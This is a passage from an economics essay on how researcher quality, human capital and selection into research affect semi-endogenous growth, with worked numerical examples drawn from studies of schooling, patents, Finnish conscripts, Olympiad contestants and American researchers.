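| It rose 1.25% a year for outside reasons | 3.15 | 0.77% | 0.95% |

Constant quality and quality that rises with technology give identical forecasts as long as the feedback continues. An economist who used the β estimate of 2.4 could therefore ignore quality and still be right. But one who accounted for improving researchers by combining that β with a ξ of 1 would predict 1.8% annual growth in an economy growing at 1.25%.

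It follows that only a change in the feedback should enter the threshold when β comes from data of this kind. The condition becomes

λν + θ(ξ_new − ξ_past) > estimated β

With ν at zero and a past feedback of 1, the new feedback has to exceed 4.2 rather than 3.2. If the true β is 3.15, the Malthusian economy with a ν of 3 needs a quality feedback above 1.2 to accelerate, six times the figure calculated from the uncorrected estimate.

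Headcount has less of this problem because statistical offices count researchers. When technology increases their number, the increase appears in the data on research input, and the estimate of β accounts for it. So the evidence on headcount is better than the evidence on quality, even where the two are equivalent in the equation.

The error matters most when an estimate is close to the threshold, as some estimates for AI research are. Chan and colleagues warn that these rely on imperfect proxies for research labour, such as the number of people who have published papers in a field. That number does not change when the same people get better at their work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate returns to research of about 1 by assuming that research inputs and the efficiency of AI algorithms both tripled each year. If inputs actually grew 3.6-fold a year because of unmeasured improvements in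 quality, the estimate would be 0.86.

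## Human capital in growth theory and growth accounts

Steady growth in researcher quality can replace growth in the number of researchers, but the calculations so far have assumed that quality grows steadily without explaining why. Human capital theory could provide an explanation. Economists use "human capital" to mean a person's productive skills, and they assume that people build it up by spending time or money on learning, much as firms build up machinery by investing. Combining this theory with a model of research gives growth that continues without a rising population, but only if skill grows without limit, which is hard to reconcile with finite lives.

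### The Uzawa–Lucas equation

Hirofumi Uzawa published the first growth model centred on education in 1965. More than twenty years later, Lucas (1988), in *On the Mechanics of Economic Development*, modified it to help explain why growth rates differ so much between countries. People in the model divide their time between production and learning. Let u be the share of time they spend learning, b the effectiveness of that time, and q the skill of each person. Then

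dq/dt = b u q

Dividing by q gives a skill growth rate of bu. If b is 0.05 and people spend a fifth of their time learning, skill grows by 1% a year. This rate stays constant because a person with twice the skill gains twice as much from an hour of study.

People produce nothing while they are studying. Suppose they raise their learning time from 20% to 25%. Their working time falls from 80% to 75%, so output drops by about 6%. But skill now grows at 1.25% a year instead of 1%, and if nothing else changes, output catches up with its old path after about 26 years and then stays above it.

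The Uzawa–Lucas equation has the same form as Romer's equation for ideas with β = 0, with skill in place of technology. It lets the stock of human capital grow, whereas Romer's main model holds it fixed. In another paper, for the Brookings Institution, Romer (1990) again made technological change depend on educated human capital rather than headcount.

### Growth with a constant or shrinking population

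When the number of researchers grows at rate n and their quality at rate m, long-run technology growth is (λn + θm)/β. In the Uzawa–Lucas equation, m equals bu, so with a constant population, technology grows at θbu/β for as long as people keep learning. If the population is shrinking, technology still grows if θbu exceeds λ times the rate of decline.

Skill also affects income in two ways, because skilled workers produce more with existing technology and skilled researchers improve the technology. If population is constant and skill grows by 1% a year, with λ = θ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, technology grows by 0.31% a year and income per person by 1.31%. Most of the rise in living standards would then come from better workers rather than from new ideas.

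In *Is Declining Productivity Inevitable?*, Dalgaard and Kreiner (2001) added human capital to a basic research model and concluded that population growth is "neither necessary nor conducive" to economic growth. Population growth doesn't help in their model because people pay for education out of output, and a larger population must spend more to maintain the same level of skill per person.

A simplified equation shows how this dilution works. Suppose skill per person would grow at rate s in a constant population, and each percentage point of population growth lowers that rate by d points because newcomers arrive without skills. Long-run technology growth is then

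g = (θs + (λ − θd)n) / β

If d is 1 and research input is in efficiency units, the extra researchers exactly offset the dilution, so technology grows at the same rate regardless of population growth. Faster population growth still slows the growth of income per person, because each worker is less skilled. With the exponents used here, population growth lowers the growth of income per person once d is above about 0.24.

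Population growth can therefore raise or lower economic growth, depending on the strength of the dilution. *The Role of Human Capital and Population Growth in R&D-based Models* (Strulik, 2005) uses a richer model, in which research both creates new goods and improves existing ones, and each activity produces knowledge that helps the other. Population growth can again raise or lower economic growth, but faster skill accumulation always raises it.

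Neither model explains why population growth slowed. Strulik, Prettner and Fürnkranz-Prskawetz (2013), in *The past and future of knowledge-based growth*, let parents choose how many children to have and how much schooling to give them. The model generates research-based growth, followed by mass education and the demographic transition. Population growth and innovation rise together at first, but the correlation later turns negative, a change they call the "population-productivity reversal". Families have fewer children and educate each one more, so headcount grows more slowly while quality rises.

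Consistent with this prediction, Strulik and colleagues report that the correlation between population growth and productivity growth turned negative during the twentieth century. But comparisons between countries cannot settle whether skill has replaced headcount, because Jones points out that his own model also implies a negative correlation. A country with fast population growth has to spread its machinery over more workers, while the ideas it uses come from researchers around the world. In his model, India's large population has little effect on India's technology, which depends instead on the combined research effort of the countries near the technological frontier, and there is only one such group to observe.

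### Can skill grow forever?

All of this depends on the q on the right-hand side of the Uzawa–Lucas equation having an exponent of exactly 1. Replace q with q^η, and the growth rate of skill becomes

b u q^(η−1)

Each gain in skill makes the next percentage gain smaller if η is below 1, while skill growth accelerates without limit if η is above 1. In the table, skill initially grows at 1% a year and the time spent learning is constant.

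| η | Skill growth after 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80% | 0.67% | 0.50% | zero |
| 0.9 | 0.95% | 0.91% | 0.83% | zero |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.1 | 1.05% | 1.11% | 1.25% | infinite after 1,000 years |

Economists call this a knife-edge assumption. In 1994 Robert Solow criticized it in models where growth comes from accumulating capital, writing that you would have to "believe in the tooth fairy" to expect exactly constant returns. Others later extended his criticism to models of research, and it applies equally to skill.

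Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) replied in defense of the research models in *Endogenous Growth*. They argue that returns don't have to be constant at every level of knowledge, and can fall, rise or alternate, as long as growth with a fixed workforce approaches some positive rate as knowledge accumulates. In one of their examples, this happens whenever the elasticity of substitution between researchers and existing knowledge is above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, lasting growth needs a growing population. The usual semi-endogenous formula, including the idea production function used here, sets the elasticity at exactly 1, and they see no particular reason to believe in that value either.

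They also ask why new information should become useless for producing further ideas just because much other information already exists. The question is reasonable for knowledge but less helpful for skill, which is lost when its owner dies.

In the table, an η of 0.9 gives almost the same growth as an η of 1 for a century or more. A simpler defence of the equation is therefore that it could be wrong about the distant future and still be useful. This defence only works if η is close to 1 for real people over several generations, and the evidence on schooling gives little reason to think it is.

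That evidence comes mostly from wages. Comparing workers with different amounts of schooling in the same economy, labour economists find that one more year raises a person's wage by roughly 7%. Jones builds this into his growth account with the equation

q = e^(0.07s)

where s is years of schooling. Within a single lifetime, this is what the Uzawa–Lucas equation predicts for someone who studies full-time with b = 0.07. The two differ only in where the next generation begins. In Jones's equation, every child starts from the same point, so a generation with the same schooling as its parents ends up with the same skill. For the Uzawa–Lucas equation to describe a society of mortal people, children must start with more skill when their parents had more. Wage comparisons within one economy can't show whether they do, since the workers in them mostly started from similar points.

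The history of schooling is more informative. Average schooling among American adults rose from about 8.5 years in 1950 to about 12.5 in 1993. If b had stayed the same, skill growth should have risen by nearly half. Jones argues that the data show no such acceleration, and that American income per person has grown steadily at about 1.8% a year for 125 years. A decline in growth from some other source could have hidden the effect, but only if it had closely offset the rise.

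If every child starts from the same point, skill can't keep growing unless schooling keeps getting longer. The four extra years of schooling in Jones's data raised skill by about 28%, or 0.63% a year. Continuing at that rate would require nine more years of schooling every century. Longer lives don't necessarily leave more time for school. Life expectancy in the United States rose from 68.1 years in 1950 to 76.5 in 1997, but the average retirement age for men fell from 68.7 to 63.7 between 1950 and 1989.

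Researcher quality has to rise much faster when population is falling. Suppose a generation lasts 30 years and couples have 1.5 children on average, so that each generation is a quarter smaller than the last. To keep research input constant, each generation of researchers has to be a third better than the one before, which takes about four more years of schooling per generation. To sustain technology growth of 1.25% a year, each generation has to be more than four times as good as the last, which would take about 21 more years of schooling per generation.

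Defenders of the Uzawa–Lucas equation can reply that children, in effect, start ahead of their parents because they have better teachers, textbooks and methods. Students now learn in one term mathematics that took decades to discover. But these improvements are part of technology. If they are what raises skill, quality depends on technology through the feedback ξ, and growth in a constant population fades unless ξ is above 3.2. The result that growth can continue without population growth requires skill to keep rising even if technology stands still.

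### How much American growth came from education?

Even if schooling can't raise skill forever, it could have been important to growth while it was rising. Jones estimated its contribution to growth in American output per hour, which averaged 2.00% a year between 1950 and 1993. He multiplied the increase in schooling by the 7% return, then subtracted the result and the contribution of capital from total growth. He attributed the rest to ideas, and divided it between the rising share of workers doing research and the growth of the workforce, both of which increased the number of researchers. He counted researchers in the same five countries as before, since Americans also benefit from ideas discovered abroad.

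The second column of the table gives his results. The third shows the results of the same calculation if researchers' skills grew 0.63% a year, the same rate as other workers' skills. Columns may not sum to 100% because of rounding.

| Source of growth | Jones's account | If researcher quality also rose |
|---|---|---|
| Capital per unit of output | 4% | 4% |
| Workers moving out of production | −1% | −1% |
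| More skilled workers | 32% | 32% |
| More skilled researchers | 0% (assumed) | 7% |
| Larger share of workers in research | 49% | 43% |
| Growth of the workforce | 16% | 14% |

The 32% that Jones attributes to education comes entirely from the effect of schooling on people who produce goods and services. Schooling would have made them more productive even if nobody had discovered anything. The third column raises education's total to 39%, but most of the growth from ideas still comes from the number of researchers rather than their quality.

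In another version of the account, Jones did not require growth to be steady over the period. Education again accounted for 32% of growth, while workforce growth accounted for 3% to 20%, depending on how strongly technology responds to research effort. He also warns that the number of researchers is hard to measure. Research became more formal over these decades, so some of the apparent increase may be people who were already doing research but weren't counted. If the share of workers in research grew only half as fast as measured, workforce growth would account for 25% of growth in output per hour.

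Neither schooling nor the research share can keep rising indefinitely. Jones calculates that without those increases, long-run growth would be about 0.3% a year if the workforce kept growing at the same rate. With middling values for the exponents, productivity growth would take about 26 years to fall by half once the research share stopped rising. He also gives a reason to doubt this forecast. Much of American growth in the nineteenth century came from a rising rate of investment in machinery and buildings. When that rise ended, growth did not slow, because education and research replaced it as sources of growth.

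### Educated elites in French industrialization

A national average of years of schooling may be a poor guide to the quality of researchers, who are a tiny part of the workforce. Britain, for example, led the Industrial Revolution even though only 11% of its children were enrolled in primary school as late as 1855, while Scandinavia was fully literate by 1800 and remained poor. Many historians concluded from this that human capital hardly mattered.

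Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2015), in *Human Capital and Industrialization*, suspected that those historians were measuring the wrong people. They used subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, a mid-eighteenth-century French compilation of scientific and technical knowledge, to find the most educated people. One of its publishers kept a list of every subscription to the best-selling edition, including 7,081 in France. They compared this list with the 1750 populations of 193 French cities and found subscribers in 85 of them, ranging from 0.5 per 1,000 inhabitants in Strasbourg to 16.3 in Valence. To measure average skill, they used the percentage of men who could sign their own marriage certificate. This percentage was unrelated to the number of subscribers.

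Cities with more subscribers per person grew faster between 1750 and 1850, and the relationship was stronger than it had been before 1750. Soldiers from regions with more subscribers were taller after 1820, which suggests better living standards, but there had been no significant difference before 1750. More literate places, by contrast, were richer at any given time but did not grow faster.

A survey of 14,238 French firms from 1839 to 1847 gives a clue to the mechanism. Squicciarini and Voigtländer used British patents to separate innovative industries from traditional ones. Firms were more productive where there had been more subscribers, but only in innovative industries. The entrepreneur Camille Beauvais, for instance, hired a distinguished chemist to help with his model silk farm near Paris. Together they more than doubled the silk obtained from each egg, and Beauvais taught their methods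 to growers who took them across France.

Subscribers were often rich, so their money may have mattered more than their knowledge. Squicciarini and Voigtländer find this unlikely because cities with many noble families grew faster only if they also had many subscribers. They also find that total book sales did not predict growth. But they do not claim that the *Encyclopédie* created the local elites, and they accept that culture, institutions or geography may explain both the elites and the growth.

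The French evidence suggests that the best-educated people can matter even when average education does not. But it gives no estimate of θ, because it mostly concerns how well firms adopted new machines, many of them British, rather than how quickly people invented them. Places with more subscribers also displayed more innovations per person at the 1851 World's Fair in London, which is closer to a measure of invention.

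### The burden of knowledge

More education need not mean better researchers if there is more to learn before they can start. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, Benjamin Jones (2008; not the Charles Jones of the growth accounts) argues that progress makes training harder. Unlike machines and books, which can be handed on intact, people are born knowing almost nothing. As knowledge accumulates, new inventors have to study for longer, which leaves less of their lives for inventing, or learn a smaller part of their field, which makes them depend on teams. For example, Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin.

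To test this argument, Benjamin Jones used 2.1 million patents that the United States granted between 1975 and 1999. Because patents do not record ages, he searched a public website for the birth dates of 224,152 inventors and found a unique match for 56,281 of them. He found three trends:

| Measure | Change over time |
|---|---|
| Average number of inventors per patent | from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 in 1999 |
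| Average age at first invention | up 0.66 years per decade |
| Chance that a lone inventor changes field between patents | down about 6% per decade |

The age trend covers people who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35 after 1985, because an older "first-time" inventor might have patents from before the data begin. The inventors with known ages were not a random sample, but accounting for their observable differences hardly changed the result. All three trends appeared in most of the 36 technological fields.

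Comparisons between fields help to rule out cheaper travel and communication as the whole explanation for larger teams. For each patent, Benjamin Jones counted the earlier patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on, as a measure of how much knowledge it built on. Patents that built on more knowledge had larger teams, and lone inventors in those areas were less likely to change field. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices.

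Age at first invention, by contrast, was about 29 in nearly every field, whether people were designing furniture or nuclear equipment. Benjamin Jones explains this with a model in which people choose their field. If a field takes longer to learn, fewer people enter it, and those who do face less competition. People keep moving between fields until lifetime incomes are equal. They then choose the same amount of education in every field, so inventors in more demanding fields learn a narrower part of their field.

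His model makes it possible to express the burden as a quality feedback. Suppose that a 1% rise in technology adds d_K% to the knowledge in a field, while rising incomes lead each inventor to learn k% more. The share of the field that an inventor knows then changes in proportion to A^(k − d_K), so it shrinks whenever knowledge grows faster than learning. If a 1% fall in this share lowers an inventor's output by c%, the quality term in the growth equation becomes

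θξ = −c(d_K − k)

The feedback ξ is therefore negative when inventors are becoming more specialized. Long-run growth is still λn/(β − θξ), but a negative ξ makes the denominator larger. For example, if headcount grows by 4% a year and the true β is 2.4, a ξ of −1 gives long-run growth of 0.95% a year instead of 1.25%.

The patent data don't provide a value for ξ. The loss from starting later is relatively small. If inventors work from age 29 to 64, a delay of 0.66 years per decade shortens their careers by about 0.2% a year, while schooling raised the average worker's skill by 0.63% a year. The loss could be larger if people are most inventive when young, a concern Benjamin Jones (2010), in *Age and Great Invention*, raises about the rising age at which people produce notable inventions. The loss from specialization could be much larger. If each inventor put as much work into a patent in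 1999 as in 1975, the growth in team size means patents per inventor fell by about a quarter. But inventors on larger teams may each do less work on a patent, and the inventions may have become more valuable.

The growth accounts and the burden of knowledge argument also treat education differently. The 7% return comes from comparing people who were working at the same time and so faced the same stock of knowledge. Someone with 16 years of schooling in 1993 was more productive than a colleague with 12, but may have been further from the frontier of their field than someone with 16 years of schooling in 1950. The 7% return is therefore compatible with a growing burden of knowledge, and rising education alone does not show that researchers have become better at finding new ideas.

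Benjamin Jones notes that the burden affects growth in the same way as a shrinking supply of undiscovered ideas, so economists may have been measuring it as part of β. If the estimate of 2.4 from headcount data includes a ξ of −1, the true β is 1.65, and the growing demands of training account for the other 0.75. If researchers could keep up with the frontier without losing breadth or working time, long-run growth would rise from 1.25% to about 1.8% a year, and the headcount feedback needed for explosive growth would fall from 3.2 to 2.2.

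## Cognitive ability and inventive output among individuals

Growth accounts don't measure researcher quality directly, so they can't show how much more a better researcher produces. Studies of individuals come closer because they compare people's test scores with their later patents or papers. Most of these studies start with teenagers or young adults and follow all of them, including the many who never do research. This makes the results harder to relate to the idea production function. People with high scores add to headcount (L) if they are more likely to become researchers, but they add to quality (q) only if they also achieve more than other researchers.

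### Test scores of Finnish conscripts

More than three-quarters of Finnish men do military service, and they take an intelligence test in their first weeks. Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2017), in *The Social Origins of Inventors*, linked these scores to European patent records for 352,668 men born between 1961 and 1984, of whom 4,754 became inventors. The paper uses the visuospatial part of the test, in which recruits complete a pattern with a missing piece, because schooling seems to affect it less than the verbal and arithmetic parts.

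The table's second column gives shares calculated from the study's counts. The third gives the study's estimate of how much each group differs from men just below the middle, after accounting for parents' income, occupation and education and the man's own age, region and language.

| Test score percentile | Share who became inventors | Difference after controls (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
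| 1–10 | 0.2% | −0.4 |
| 41–50 | 0.8% | 0 (reference group) |
| 71–80 | 2.0% | +1.0 |
| 81–90 | 2.5% | +1.5 |
| 91–95 | 3.6% | +2.4 |
| 96–100 | 4.9% | +3.5 |

Men in the top 5% of cognitive test scores were about six times as likely to invent something as men near the middle, and adding controls reduces the gap only from 4.1 percentage points to 3.5. High scores also seem to matter for invention in particular, rather than for getting prestigious jobs in general. They account for 66% of the variation the model explains in who becomes an inventor, but only 8% for doctors and 5% for lawyers.

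Even so, the test is a poor predictor of whether any one man will become an inventor. All the variables together explain 1.7% of the variation in who becomes an inventor, although the figure is low partly because inventors are so rare. Among men in the top 5% of test scores, 95% never patented anything.

Patent counts help separate the number of inventors from their quality. Men in the top 5% produced an average of 0.059 more patents each than the reference group, and their chance of being an inventor was 0.035 higher, or about 1.7 patents for each additional inventor. For men between the 81st and 90th percentiles, the figure is about 1.3. High scorers therefore differ from the reference group mainly in whether they invent at all, and much less in how many patents they produce if they do. Patents vary enormously in value, but Aghion and colleagues report similar patterns in citations to each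 man's most cited patent.

### Ability, family and schooling

To check whether a high test score might simply reflect a favourable childhood, Aghion and colleagues compared 82,054 brothers born within three years of each other, who had the same parents and much the same upbringing. Within families, a score in the top 5% raised the chance of inventing by 3.2 percentage points. The estimate for the same men without the within-family comparison was 3.5 points, so differences between families explain little of the effect. Other explanations remain possible, since the abler brother may also have had better teachers or more encouragement.

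Education accounts for more of the effect of a top score, which falls from 3.5 points to 1.6 when Aghion and colleagues compare men with the same level and type of education. The smaller estimate is closer to what ability adds among people with the same training. The larger one is the better guide to what would happen if more people had high ability from the start, because it also reflects that able people stay in education longer and more often study science or engineering.

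Family background also matters in its own right. Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2023), in *Parental Education and Invention*, used records on 1.45 million Finnish men and women to estimate the effect on invention of having a parent with a master's degree. Because educated parents may pass on ability as well as advantages, they used the distance from each parent's birthplace to the nearest university when the parent was 19, which fell for many people when Finland opened new universities. A shorter distance made a degree more likely and presumably didn't make the parent's children more inventive in any other way.

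By this method, having a parent with a master's degree raised a child's chance of inventing by 3.3 percentage points, about five times the average chance of 0.67%. The estimate applies only to families in which distance determined whether a parent got a degree. The effect was much weaker after Finland introduced comprehensive schools in the 1970s, which suggests that much of it came from access to education rather than inherited ability.

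Test scores may depend on upbringing. The Finnish school reform raised verbal scores but had no measurable effect on visuospatial ones, while a Swedish study found that mothers' education improved their sons' overall cognitive ability. If parents raise their children's scores, some of the parents' influence will appear as an effect of ability in a regression that holds scores constant.

Ability and opportunity also reinforce each other. In the conscript data, having a father among the top 5% of earners added 0.6 percentage points to the chance of inventing for most men, but 2.1 percentage points for men with scores in the top 5%. The effect of ability on invention is therefore likely to differ between countries and periods, depending on how many able people get the chance to use their ability.

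### Mathematical Olympiad scores and later research

The Finnish data group together everyone in the top 5%, although researchers in demanding fields may come from a much narrower group. The International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for each country's best secondary-school students, allows comparisons within that narrower group. Contestants attempt six problems worth seven points each. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) tracks the mathematics doctorates, publications and citations of all 4,710 people who last took part between 1981 and 2000.

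The average score was 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11. Agarwal and Gaule found that, among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with 2.6% more publications, 4.3% more citations and a one-percentage-point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on easier ones.

The differences were largest for exceptional achievements. Among people with doctorates in mathematics, Olympiad gold medallists were fifty times as likely as graduates of the ten leading departments to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject. That ratio is based on very few people, since only 0.2% of the contestants, or about nine, won a Fields Medal.

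The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, a long-running American project, identified children in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning and followed them through their careers. Those who scored highest within the 1% earned more doctorates and patents than the rest of the group, so the advantage of higher ability does not seem to stop at some threshold.

Opportunity matters at this level too. Agarwal and Gaule found that contestants from low-income countries produced far less mathematics than contestants from rich countries with the same score. They reported gaps of 34% in publications and 56% in citations, but these figures are log coefficients read directly as percentages, and the exact gaps are about 29% and 43%. Coming from a low-income country lowered output about as much as scoring 12 points less, slightly more than a standard deviation. Weaker universities and lack of money are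 plausible reasons, but students in poorer countries may also have trained harder for the contest or cared less about mathematics as a career. Agarwal and Gaule use "talent" to mean problem-solving ability in the teenage years and take no position on how much of it comes from practice.

### Converting scores into efficiency units

Suppose one mathematician scored a standard deviation (11 points) higher than another at the Olympiad. At 2.6% more papers per point, the higher scorer publishes about 1.33 times as many. If papers measure contributions to research, and researchers add up in efficiency units, the higher scorer has a q of 1.33, and three such researchers contribute as much as four of the others. Measuring contributions by citations instead gives a q of about 1.6.

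Both numbers mix entry into mathematics with output per mathematician. Someone who left the subject counts as having published nothing, and only 22% of the contestants earned a doctorate in it. A rough calculation can separate these effects. Agarwal and Gaule measure output as the logarithm of publications plus one. For contestants from rich countries, this averaged 0.53, and 26% of them had doctorates. If nobody else published, those with doctorates averaged about 2. One extra percentage point of doctorates then adds 0.02 to average output, most of the 0.026 associated with an extra Olympiad point. Dividing the remaining 0.006 among the 26% who publish gives about 0.023 each. Over 11 points, that makes a working mathematician about 28% more productive, close to the 33% for contestants as a whole.

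This estimate assumes that the additional mathematicians publish as much as the average one. It also uses logarithms, which give little weight to the few people with extraordinary records, for whom Olympiad scores seem to matter most. The table applies all three values of q to the growth equation, with θ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. It shows what would happen if every researcher improved by this much at once, starting from technology growth of 1.25% a year.

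| Basis for q | q | Growth immediately afterwards | Eventual gain in technology level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per working mathematician (rough) | 1.28 | 1.5% | 8% |
| Papers per contestant | 1.33 | 1.5% | 9% |
| Citations per contestant | 1.6 | 1.8% | 16% |

If quality alone had to supply the 4% annual growth in research input, researchers would have to improve by one standard deviation every seven years if q were 1.33 per standard deviation, and every twelve years even if q were 1.6. These are standard deviations among Olympiad contestants, whose ability varies much less than that of the general population.

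### Unequal output and unequal ability

The output of working scientists varies far more than these conversions suggest. Because paper counts are an unreliable measure of output, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, developed a method that doesn't require measuring it. Their survey asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. Someone who would give up $5,000 for a grant that a colleague values at $500 presumably expects to achieve more with it. In the simplest version of their model, where everyone values research output equally, that person is ten times as productive as the colleague.

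Bertolotti and colleagues estimate that, within broad fields, a researcher at the 90th percentile of productivity is about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. The ratio falls to about 29 when they compare people in narrower fields and adjust for other differences. They consider these numbers plausible upper bounds. The survey answers concern hypothetical choices and reflect what researchers believe about themselves. Any resource the survey missed, such as an unusually good laboratory, would count as productivity.

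Even an accurate ratio of 29 would not mean that researchers' abilities differ by a factor of 29. Differences in productivity explain only about half of the variation in output between researchers in the study, and most of the rest comes from differences in funding and time. The productivity estimates themselves may partly reflect what sociologists call cumulative advantage. A scientist whose first project happens to succeed gets grants and good students, which make the next project more likely to succeed, so two equally able people can end up with very different productivity. The way credit is assigned widens the gap in publication and citation records, because the first person to publish a discovery usually gets more recognition than a rival who finishes a month later with equally good work.

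Bertolotti and colleagues can't separate fixed ability from cumulative advantage, but the table shows how much the split between them matters. It assumes that productivity is lognormal (its logarithm follows a bell curve) with a ratio of 29, and that ability is independent of the other influences.

| Share of the variation due to fixed ability | Ability ratio, 90th to 10th percentile | Output of the ablest tenth, if all had equal resources and luck |
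|---|---|---|
| All | 29 | 51% of the total |
| Half | 11 | 36% |
| A quarter | 5.4 | 27% |

If three-quarters of the variation came from sources other than ability, the ratio for ability would be 5.4 instead of 29. In efficiency units, one researcher at the 90th percentile would still replace about five at the 10th.

Resources do not always go to the people who would use them best. The funding and time that researchers had generally correlated at between 0.4 and 0.8 with the amounts that would maximize total output. Bertolotti and colleagues calculate that reallocating existing resources could raise scientific output by about 160%. If their upper bounds are roughly right, science could gain a lot of effective research input without recruiting more researchers or making existing ones more able.

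### From individuals to the whole economy

The quality exponent θ describes how total progress changes when all researchers improve. A comparison between two people can overestimate or underestimate this effect.

Counting only a researcher's own publications understates their contribution if they also make their colleagues more productive. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied the early deaths of 112 eminent scientists and found that their co-authors became less productive afterwards. Successful scientists tend to work with each other, so a correlation between their records would be weak evidence that one made the other more productive. An early death separates them for reasons that usually have nothing to do with the co-author's ability. Aghion and colleagues call this the first convincing evidence that exposure to eminent scientists affects the production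 of new ideas.

Competition works in the opposite direction. Suppose two mathematicians with equal chances are racing to prove the same theorem. If one improves enough to win every time, her expected output doubles and her rival's falls to zero, but together they still produce one theorem, perhaps a few months sooner. If both improve equally, their chances stay even and the only benefit is the earlier proof. Agarwal and Gaule acknowledge a related problem with jobs. After the Soviet Union collapsed, talented Russian mathematicians moved to the United States and displaced some American ones because university posts were limited.

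The same problem affects a simulation by Aghion and colleagues in which every Finnish man has a test score in the top 10%. The number of inventors rises to 2.8 times its actual level, but only because the simulation assumes that each man's chance of inventing doesn't depend on how many others have high scores. Some of these men would patent the same inventions or compete for the same research jobs.

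Extrapolating beyond the human range is harder still, because none of these studies includes anyone outside it. The Olympiad results fit a rule in which each standard deviation of ability multiplies output by 1.33, but a rule in which each one adds 33% of the starting level would look much the same in the data. An increase of two standard deviations multiplies output by 1.8 under the first rule and 1.7 under the second. An increase of ten multiplies it by about 17 under the first and 4.3 under the second.

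## Who becomes a researcher, and how average quality changes

The studies of individuals take each person's ability as given and measure what they produce. For a whole economy, who goes into research also matters. New researchers would otherwise have done something else, so headcount and average quality tend to change together. If the most able people enter research first, every expansion brings in people less able than those already there.

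### Dilution when the research share rises

Suppose researchers add up in efficiency units and research ability has a Pareto tail, which means that the fraction of people with ability above some high level q is proportional to q^(−k). A low k means very large differences at the top, and k must be above 1 for average ability to be finite. If the ablest share s of the population does research, the least able researcher has ability proportional to s^(−1/k), since that is the level that exactly a share s of people exceed. In a Pareto tail, the average above any cutoff is k/(k−1) times the cutoff, so the average researcher's ability is also proportional to s^(−1/k). Multiplying this by the number of researchers, sN in a population of N, gives total research input:

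R = qL ∝ N s^(1−1/k)

The table shows what happens when the share doubles.

| k | Average quality | Research input |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −37% | × 1.26 |
| 2 | −29% | × 1.41 |
| 3 | −21% | × 1.59 |
| 5 | −13% | × 1.74 |
| Infinite (everyone equally able) | unchanged | × 2 |

With k = 2, the least able researcher is always half as able as the average one. The last row describes copies of a single AI model, which all have the same ability, so running more of them doesn't lower the average.

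Population growth causes none either. If the population doubles and the share doing research stays the same, there are twice as many people at every level of ability, and research input doubles. With population growing at n and the share at g_s, research input grows at

g_R = n + (1 − 1/k) g_s

Once the share of the population working in research stops rising, average researcher quality stays at its new, lower level, and research input grows at the same rate as population.

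The explosion threshold therefore depends on where extra researchers come from. The earlier threshold of 3.2 for the headcount feedback ν assumes that new researchers are as good as existing ones, which is reasonable if technology enlarges the whole population. If technology instead draws a larger share of a fixed population into research, only half of the extra headcount is effective when k is 2, so ν must exceed 6.4.

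Dilution also affects estimates of β. Suppose headcount grows by 4% a year, with one point coming from population and three from a rising share. With k = 2, research input grows by only 2.5%. An economist who counts heads would estimate β at 2.4 when its true value is 1.5. Unmeasured improvements in quality cause the opposite error. Overestimating β makes forecasts too pessimistic. Once the share stops rising, the headcount estimate implies long-run growth of 0.31% a year, while the true figure is 0.5%.

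### Estimating the fall in ability

The best potential researchers don't always become researchers. People choose careers partly by comparing what they would earn in each, so the choice depends partly on how good they are at research relative to other work. Economists call a model of this choice a Roy model, after A. D. Roy, who described it in 1951. If the best potential researchers would make even better managers, research might attract people of middling ability, and higher pay for researchers could raise average quality by drawing in better ones. Higher pay lowers average quality only if the marginal researcher, the one closest to choosing another job, is worse than average.

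Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimated a Roy model for the United States. In the model, people first decide whether to go to college, and graduates then choose between research and other work. Each person has a general ability useful in any graduate job, one specific to research and one specific to other graduate work.

The data come from a survey that asks college graduates what they mainly do at work. Ekerdt and Wu count scientists, engineers and people in related occupations as researchers if they answer "research" or "development". They then apply the proportion of researchers in each occupation to census data going back to 1960. Between 1960 and 2017, researchers rose from 0.6% to 1.4% of the workforce because far more people went to college. Graduates rose from about 10% of the workforce to 37%, while the proportion of graduates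 doing research fell from 5.6% to 3.7%.

Earnings give two kinds of evidence about the ability of the people who were drawn in:

- Graduates who leave research earn about 8% less beforehand than researchers who stay, while graduates who move into research earn about 20% more beforehand than other graduates who stay where they are. If the people who switch are those closest to the margin, the marginal researcher is less able than the average one.
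- Earnings became more unequal among both researchers and other graduates as college expanded. The model's explanation is that colleges were admitting people further and further below the existing graduates in ability.

Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 48.9% between 1960 and 2017. Almost all of the fall came from more people going to college. The share of graduates who chose research declined, which slightly raised average ability because those who still chose it were a little better at it.

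By these figures, the share of the workforce in research rose 2.3-fold, but research input per worker rose only about 17%. The Pareto formula with k = 2 predicts a 34% fall in average ability, so the estimated dilution is unusually strong.

### What a lower β implies

Ekerdt and Wu set λ to 1 and put the growth of researcher numbers at about 2.6% a year. The 48.9% fall in average researcher quality over 57 years averages about 1.2% a year, so research input grew by roughly 1.4% a year. Dividing that rate by the growth rate of productivity gives β. Their example uses productivity growth of 1.5% a year, and the other two rows apply the same method to slower and faster growth. The last two columns assume that population grows by 1% a year.

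| Productivity growth | β from headcount | β allowing for selection | Long-run growth from headcount | Long-run growth allowing for selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.39% | 0.71% |
| 1.5% | 1.72 | 0.93 | 0.58% | 1.08% |
| 2% | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.78% | 1.43% |

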